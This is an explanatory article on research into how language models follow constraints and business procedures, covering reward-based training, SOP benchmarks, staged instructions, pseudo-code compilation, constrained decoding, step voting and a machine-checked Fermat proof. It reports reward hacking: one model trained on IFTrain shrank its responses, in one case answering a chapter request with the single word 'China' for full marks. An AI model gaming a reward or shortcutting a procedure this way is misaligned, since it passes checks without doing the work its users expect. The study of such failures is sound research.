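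Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct this with a second model that scored overall quality. If a response had earned some reward for meeting its constraints, they added 1 when its quality score was above a threshold and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to about 30%, which erased most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints. Training with this combined reward lasted 1,100 steps, and longer training might have recovered some of the loss.

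Goldstein and colleagues put the task itself into the reward. Their training set, LIFT-Train, asks for documents in the same way as their benchmark, and some of its constraints specify what a section must discuss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on LIFT-Train and, separately, on IFTrain, the training set from Pyatkin and colleagues, for 180 steps each. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench resemble neither training set:

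| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.723 |
| IFBench | 0.270 | 0.430 | 0.278 |
| LIFT-Bench | 0.423 | 0.451 | 0.822 |
| AdvancedIF | 0.392 | 0.374 | 0.401 |
| ComplexBench | 0.324 | 0.316 | 0.327 |

During training on IFTrain, the median response length fell from 114 words to 28.5, and then to 18 by step 390. By then, 38% of the responses scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words. When asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution that used no word more than four times, the model answered with the single word "China" and received full marks. Training on LIFT-Train produced no such short, high-scoring responses, and the median stayed between 389 and 534 words.

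LIFT-Train therefore prevented this form of reward hacking, but the table shows little general improvement in following instructions. Each training set mainly improved the benchmarks most like it, and LIFT-Train added less than a point on the two unrelated ones. On LIFT-Bench, the trained 7-billion-parameter model came close to the 0.83 average of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8. However, the same scoring system produced both its training reward and its test score. The language model that judges content in that system is lenient, so some of the gain may come from learning what the judge accepts.

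### A trained small model and an untrained larger one

Of these experiments, the closest to a workplace protocol concerns debt collection. Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, built an agent that makes collection calls in Thailand, where a collector must not disclose a debt to anyone but the debtor. The agent has to confirm who is on the line, make the required disclosures, use the right software tools and record the outcome. Its instructions include this procedure, which varies by creditor.

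The researchers wanted to train a model once and have it follow procedures it had never seen. They wrote eight base procedures, set one aside and altered the other seven to make 297 variants, changing tool names, payment-request limits and the order of some checks. A program then followed each variant to generate conversations, 2,506 in total. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on these, training a small add-on while the original 9 billion parameters stayed fixed. Training took about five hours on one graphics processor.

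The test had 43 scenarios from four procedures absent from the training data. A scenario counted as passed only if the model passed every check in it:

| Model | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters, untrained | 15 of 43 |
| 9 billion parameters, trained | 40 of 43 |
| 27 billion parameters, untrained | 37 of 43 |

"Untrained" here means without the training on procedures. After that training, 25 scenarios went from fail to pass, and none went from pass to fail. On the 21 scenarios based on the procedure held out of training entirely, passes rose from 8 to 18.

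Training mostly improved how well the model followed the procedure, and only slightly improved how well it understood the caller. Before training, the 9-billion-parameter model already passed at least 97% of checks such as whether it had passed on the caller's information correctly. Training raised its pass rate from 67%–71% to 93%–100% on checks of whether it had used the tools the procedure required and recorded the prescribed outcome.

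The untrained 27-billion-parameter model passed more than twice as many scenarios as the untrained 9-billion-parameter one, which is some evidence that size helps. But training was more practical for these clients because the larger model did not fit on their hardware at standard precision.

Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about size from the comparison. They tested only one larger model and did not train it on the procedures, so the experiment does not show how much the 27-billion-parameter model would have gained from the same training. They also consider 43 scenarios too few to support such conclusions. The trained model's lead of three scenarios could easily be due to chance. Results also varied between runs of one model on the same 21 scenarios, which passed 8 in one run and 9 in another.

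The sample is also too small to establish reliability. The trained model passed all 22 scenarios from the three procedures that resembled its training data, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 13%.

The training conversations and the tests came from the same machine-readable version of each procedure, so an error in that version could affect both. An audit found 11 defects, three of which the tests could not detect. In three procedures, for example, a customer's silence led to an outcome that counted as a success, so a model that followed those procedures perfectly would have recorded the wrong result and passed the test.

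## Workplace procedures and outside enforcement

A standard operating procedure (SOP) tells a company's staff how to handle a routine task, such as registering a patient or vetting a business customer. SOPs are usually messier than laboratory tests because the right path depends on the case, many steps need a lookup in another system, and exceptions can override the usual rule. In *SOP-Maze*, Wang, Tang and colleagues turned data from 23 real business procedures into 397 test cases with 3,422 subtasks, more than eight per case.

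Companies can also surround a model with software that restricts, sequences or checks its output. This outside enforcement often improves adherence without a larger model, but some kinds work only with a capable model.

### Instructions with more than one meaning

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon benchmark of workplace procedures, gives an example from patient registration at a Texas health centre. One step tells staff to verify all insurance coverage several days before the appointment, and a later step tells them to verify insurance information before check-in. Neither step explains how to do this or why the procedure requires it twice. People who work there probably know whether the later step means a full second check or a quick confirmation, but a model that has only the document must guess.

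The vanishing-failure reading is false for procedures like this one, because more parameters can't supply the missing information. Suppose 70% of clinics using this wording want a full second check and 30% want a quick confirmation. A model that sees only the text does best by always assuming a full check, which is wrong for 30% of the clinics. A larger model might be better at working out which meaning is more common, but it would still be wrong for at least 30% of them unless it asked someone or saw other evidence, such as records of past cases.

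In the refund check, the sentence "The day of delivery is day 0" prevents a similar problem. Without it, counting 31 days for the lamp and refusing the refund would have been reasonable.

Clearer wording can help a great deal without any change to the model. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters rewrote SOP-Bench procedures to include requirement words such as MUST and MAY, the exact tool for each step, numerical thresholds and instructions for unusual cases. DeepSeek V3.2's average accuracy across 12 procedures rose from 61% to 83%. Adding only the requirement words made almost no difference in early trials, and appending tool information to the original text added less than a point. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from details that the original procedures implied or left out. About 4 of the 22 points came from correct answers the model reached without following the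 procedure.

### Results on SOP-Bench

SOP-Bench has 2,411 tasks from 12 business domains. Industry experts drafted the procedures, a language model refined them and generated the tools and data, and experts checked the results. The tested model receives the whole procedure, one case and a set of tools that return stored results. The main score is the share of cases in which the final output matches the expected one, so it measures answer accuracy rather than adherence to the procedure.

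Nandi and colleagues ran the models in two kinds of software. A function-calling agent lets the model use tools until it gives an answer, while a ReAct agent has it alternate written reasoning with tool calls. Here are some of the results for Claude 4 Opus, with the best result from any combination of model and agent in the last column:

| Procedure | Claude 4 Opus, function calling | Claude 4 Opus, ReAct | Best combination |
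|---|---|---|---|
| Patient intake | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft inspection | 45% | 97% | 99% |
| Dangerous goods | 73% | 83% | 87% |
| Customer service | 56% | 56% | 79% |
| Content flagging | 36% | 27% | 60% |
| Video annotation | 37% | 38% | 58% |
| Business customer checks | 43% | 31% | 58% |

Changing the agent software more than doubled the same model's score on aircraft inspection but lowered it on content flagging and business customer checks. Even the perfect score on patient intake covers only 90 cases, so the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

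Procedures with more steps were not always harder. One for detecting abuse of a referral scheme has 28 steps and 12 decision points, and the average success rate on it was 84%. The average was 28% for video annotation, which has eight steps and two branches. Its text is longer, and it offers 26 tools, though the task needs only six. When Nandi and colleagues removed the other 20, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate rose from 20.8% to 37%.

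Newer models did not always do better. With the ReAct agent, the average score over all the procedures fell from 72.4% for Claude 4 Opus to 68.3% for the newer Opus, and from 68.7% for the older Sonnet to 63.3% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With function calling, neither line's average changed by more than 1.5 points. Anthropic has not published the models' parameter counts, so these are comparisons of releases, not of known sizes.

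Three of the models have published sizes. With the ReAct agent, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) scored 56.5%, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) scored 55.7%, and gpt-oss-120b scored 48.4%. These models come from different developers, so differences in training may have hidden an effect of size.

Scores on SOP-Bench have risen quickly. Nandi and colleagues reported that the two agents averaged 27% and 48% on a 2025 version with ten domains. In April 2026 results on Wizwand's leaderboard, *Instruction-following and procedural reasoning on SOP-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% in two agent frameworks and 85% in a third. Every score on the list is a multiple of five, which suggests a test of about 20 cases. A perfect score on 20 cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

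### Releasing one step at a time

With the full procedure in its prompt, Kimi K2.5 answered 71 of 90 business customer checks correctly, but in 34 of those 71 it called fewer than half of the required tools. Withholding the later steps makes such shortcuts harder. Schabert and Peters put their rewritten procedures on a server that released the next instruction only after the model reported the result of the current one. In 15,475 trials across 13 procedures, they compared this with giving the model the same text all at once.

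In the table below, a run counts as adherent if the model called at least half of the expected tools. The last two columns give the share of all runs that were both adherent and right, for 12 of the procedures:

| Model | Adherent, full text | Adherent, single steps | Adherent and right, full text | Adherent and right, single steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | 61.0% | 67.5% |
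| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 78.6% | 79.0% |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 84.8% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 85.5% | 83.8% |

On the business customer checks, Kimi K2.5's right answers fell from 71 to 54, but the number from adherent runs rose from 37 to 54. Across the 12 procedures, the share of runs with a right answer but no adherence fell from 2.1–4.5% to 0.3% or less. Part of this drop follows from the design, since the model can't reach the end without reporting on each step.

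Ministral, with 8 billion parameters, gained the most. It could apparently carry out individual steps but often failed to reconstruct the whole procedure from a long text. Even when given single steps, it did worse than any of the larger models with the full text, so the server made up for only part of the difference.

Giving models one step at a time cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much per run, and it lowered the three larger models' overall accuracy by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points. The losses were largest on procedures with many branches, where a model may need to look ahead. The share of runs that both followed the procedure and reached the right answer fell by an average of 22 points on video classification and 14 on the harder referral procedure. It rose by 40 points on detecting falsified traffic, where models had often skipped the procedure.

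The adherence measure is lenient because it covers only which tools the model called, not their order, their inputs or whether the model used the results. When Schabert and Peters required the model to call every expected tool, adherence was lower with single steps than with the full text for GLM 5 (84% against 87%) and Kimi K2.5 (83% against 89%). They argue that this stricter measure is unreliable because SOP-Bench does not list the tools each case requires. The benefit for the largest models is therefore uncertain.

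A model that follows every step of a procedure will also follow a faulty step. In a warehouse inspection procedure that Schabert and Peters excluded from their main results, the barcode tool contradicted the expected answers in 62 of 150 cases. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 45% when it received one step at a time and used the tool as instructed. With the full text it scored 57% because it bypassed the tool and read the barcode result from the case data, so a comparison of scores alone would favor the runs that broke the procedure.

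### Turning a procedure into a program

*Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) converted procedures into pseudo-code. It used SOPBench, which covers seven domains such as banking and healthcare and is a different benchmark from Amazon's SOP-Bench. In each task, the model must either carry out a customer's request or refuse it because a condition is not met. A program checks the sequence of tool calls and the final state of the database, so the score reflects adherence more directly than SOP-Bench's does.

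The compiler that does the conversion is an ordinary program, not a language model. It reads the conditions in machine-readable form and writes a main routine for each type of request and a subroutine for each condition. Each subroutine names a tool for checking its condition and requires the model to return the evidence. For the refund check, the main routine would call one subroutine to count the days, then another for either the final-sale or the defect lookup, and then grant or refuse the refund.

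Yu and colleagues first tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 125 bank tasks. The model passed 70.4% when the prompt contained the benchmark's ordinary prose instructions and 86.4% when it contained the complete pseudo-code. It passed 92.8% when software tracked its place in the pseudo-code and showed it only the current routine, which reduced the visible instructions from about 10,000 characters to 570.

Nearly all the improvement was in refusals. The share of correct refusals rose from 68.6% to 93.0% and then to 100%, while the share of requests correctly carried out was 74.4%, 71.8% and 76.9%. The perfect score on refusals is based on 86 tasks, so it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.4%. Yu and colleagues had removed nine bank tasks that no earlier configuration had passed, some because of faults in the simulator. Counting all nine as failures lowers the overall scores to 65.7%, 80.6%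 and 86.6%.

The same changes had very different effects on other models:

| Model | Prose | Pseudo-code | Pseudo-code with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81.6% | 81.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2% | 86.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

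Pseudo-code never made a model significantly worse, but guidance lowered the scores of the two weakest models by 14 and 26 points. The pattern held in other domains. Across all seven domains, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 58 tasks only with guidance and 19 only without it. Qwen2.5-7B passed 59 tasks only with guidance and 237 only without it across the six domains where Yu and colleagues compared the two conditions, which excluded hotels.

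Enforcement itself can therefore require a capable model. Both weak models could identify their position in the program when asked directly, but they didn't use this information well while working. GPT-4o mini, for example, often kept checking conditions after it had completed the request. Showing Qwen2.5-7B the rest of the program again did not help, so hidden text was not the main cause of the problem. The two weak models are older than the others, so the results don't establish a minimum size.

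Ministral's gains from single steps may seem to conflict with this. One possible reason for the difference is that Schabert and Peters's server controlled when to move to the next step and gave one concise instruction at a time. In Yu and colleagues' system, the model had to call subroutines, return their results and determine when it had finished. The studies also used different models and tasks, which could explain the difference instead.

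Other details of the software can matter even more than guidance. Qwen2.5-7B scored 5.2% on bank tasks on SOPBench's official leaderboard. In Yu and colleagues' setup, the same model scored 65.6% with the same official prose, though on a slightly different set of tasks. The best official score, recalculated for the 125 tasks, was 82.4%, shared by GPT-4o, o4-mini and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

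### Blocking actions and tokens

The guidance software recorded skipped checks but never blocked an action, because a customer may change a request or supply evidence in an unexpected order. Yu and colleagues recommend a hard block in the tool itself for irreversible actions. The shop's payment tool could calculate the number of days and block payment of an early claim unless the order record showed that the item was not a final sale. This would prevent such payments whatever the model wrote, but the model could still turn away a customer who was entitled to a refund.

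Constrained decoding applies a hard block to text. As the model writes, software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. For the refund check, the software could require this pattern:

| Line | Permitted content |
|---|---|
| Dates | Two dates |
| Days | One whole number |
| Check | "Final sale", "Not a final sale", "Defect reported" or "No defect reported" |
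| Decision | "Refund" or "No refund" |

Suppose the model, after the heading Decision, gives "Refund" a probability of 60%, "No refund" 25% and everything else 15%. Masking raises the first two to about 71% and 29% and reduces everything else to zero. Without the mask, a model of any size gives some probability to adding a fifth line. The mask makes that impossible, and the answer will have the right form unless the token limit cuts it off.

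Output that matches the pattern may still be wrong. The pattern rules out output B, whose third line reads "Within the 30-day limit", but permits output C, which miscounts the days as 31 and refuses the refund. A stricter pattern could require a defect check whenever the count is above 30, but output C would satisfy that too. The model could also write "Not a final sale" without looking at the record. To catch the miscount, the software would have to do step 2 itself by calculating the days from the two dates.

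Masking can even introduce an error. Suppose the lamp was not a final sale, and before masking the model would complete the Check line in one of these ways:

| Text | Probability | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| "Final-sale status: no" | 50% | No |
| "Not a final sale" | 45% | Yes |
| "Final sale" | 5% | Yes |

Suppose also that "Final" is a single token. It begins two of these texts, with a combined probability of 55%, and the mask allows it because "Final sale" is a permitted answer. Once the model has written it, the mask leaves only "sale". The output is "Final sale" 55% of the time, although the model originally gave the correct permitted answer nine times the probability of "Final sale". If the software always takes the most probable token, the answer is wrong every time. Accepting or rejecting complete lines would avoid this distortion, but the model might need several attempts.

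A strict pattern also keeps the model from writing out its reasoning, which can reduce accuracy. When Lei and colleagues told models to give only the answer, accuracy fell on open-ended questions. A shop could avoid this by letting the model reason freely first and applying the mask only to the final four lines.

Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia note that constrained decoding controls which tokens are allowed, not whether the reasoning is valid. Their own software applies rules to the reasoning as the model writes it. When a rule finds a violation, the software edits the text, for example by inserting required words, and the model continues from the corrected version. They tested this on generated medical cases of sudden hearing loss and a contrasting condition, and measured how often the outcome complied with the protocol:

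| Method | Sudden hearing loss | Contrasting condition |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 54.5% | 1.6% |
| Prompt for step-by-step reasoning | 25.1% | 58.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning with edits | 83.5% | 77.9% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped with one condition and hurt with the other, while the edits improved both. About a fifth of the outcomes still broke the protocol, and someone had to write rules specific to this diagnosis. Because the edits can add medical content, the gains don't show how much a mask that constrains only form would help.

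### Voting on each step

Software can also improve the content of a step by asking the model for it several times. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle at the centre of the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, completed it without a wrong move using GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly cheap model that does not reason at length before answering.

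MAKER gives each model call one decision and only the information needed to make it, according to Cognizant (2025), which employs most of the researchers. It repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, and discards responses that look suspicious.

To see why this works, suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that the votes are independent, and that all wrong votes agree with one another. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If every vote in it is reversed, the wrong answer wins instead. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the reversed one. The right answer therefore wins with probability

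pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The formula gives these results for a procedure as long as the 20-disk puzzle:

| Accuracy of one vote | Required lead (k) | Average votes per step | Errors per step after voting | Chance of an error-free run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 3 | 3.1 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 | 1 in 997 million | 99.9% |
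| 60% | 46 | 230 | 1 in 126 million | 99% |

If a model is 99% accurate on each step, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes errors about 99 times rarer, so a much longer procedure would need only a slightly larger lead. A model with 60% accuracy could also finish, but would need about 230 votes per step.

Voting on each move removes most errors before the next move builds on them. Voting on complete solutions would not have worked, because at 99% accuracy per move, practically every solution would contain an error. The context given to each voter also matters. Majority voting helped little in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum test, perhaps because every voter was given the same long conversation, whereas MAKER gave each voter only what it needed for one move.

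One successful run is weak evidence of how often MAKER would complete the whole puzzle. But the run included more than a million steps decided by voting. If these steps count as comparable, independent trials, the rule of three puts the per-step error rate after voting below about 1 in 350,000, with 95% confidence.

Voting fails when most votes are wrong. Suppose a model gets a step right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time. The right answer then wins 23% of the time if winning requires a lead of three votes, and less than 2% if it requires a lead of ten. Pushkin and Abbé saw this effect on Checker Jumping, where o4-mini is consistently wrong on a few hard steps. Voting raised its success rate from 14% to 76% with 11 checkers of each colour and from zero to 16% with 12, but the rate stayed at zero with 13.

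*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) recommends splitting such a step further or giving it to a more capable model. A larger model could still be useful for the hardest step, even if a small one can handle the rest. Dividing a procedure into steps also doesn't make errors independent. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) points out that a wrong classification in a tax case can bias later decisions on jurisdiction, rate and exemption. All the votes on the tax rate could then be for the same wrong figure.

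### A proof that a computer checks

If software can check whether a step is correct, one correct attempt is enough, even if most fail. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof in 11 days in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. Mathematicians had known since 1995 that the theorem was true, so the achievement was writing out the whole argument without gaps.

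The checked version contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. If an unchecked model got each theorem right 99.9% of the time, independently, its chance of getting them all right would be less than one in a trillion. With a checker, an agent can discard a failed proof and try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a proof takes 1/p attempts on average, and errors in rejected attempts do not end up in the finished proof.

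The checker was not enough to organise the work. In Anthropic's first attempts, the agents soon lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) helped develop. It keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies, which the agents used to choose what to prove next. The agents also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them. On the last day, after another agent objected, one agent discovered that it had approved a false lemma. Lean would not have accepted a proof of it, but the agents could have wasted time looking for one.

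Prove2Me checks each proof separately and assumes that the statements the proof depends on are true. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the team therefore rebuilt the entire proof as one project, and two outside checking tools then accepted it. One of the tools also confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the one-line goal statement that people had written. This check matters because Lean can verify that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended.

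The proof is much less orderly where Lean does not enforce rules. More than 900 files exceed the length limit of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files are word-for-word copies of statements in other files.

The work also needed a very capable model. Anthropic used an internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, that produced about six billion tokens. A checker can reject a bad proof, but the model still has to find a correct one, so a weaker model might never have finished.

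Few workplace procedures allow such a complete check. For the shop, software can confirm that two dates are 30 days apart and that the model looked up the final-sale mark. It can't determine whether a lamp that flickers only on a dimmer switch is defective, unless someone at the shop has defined "defect."
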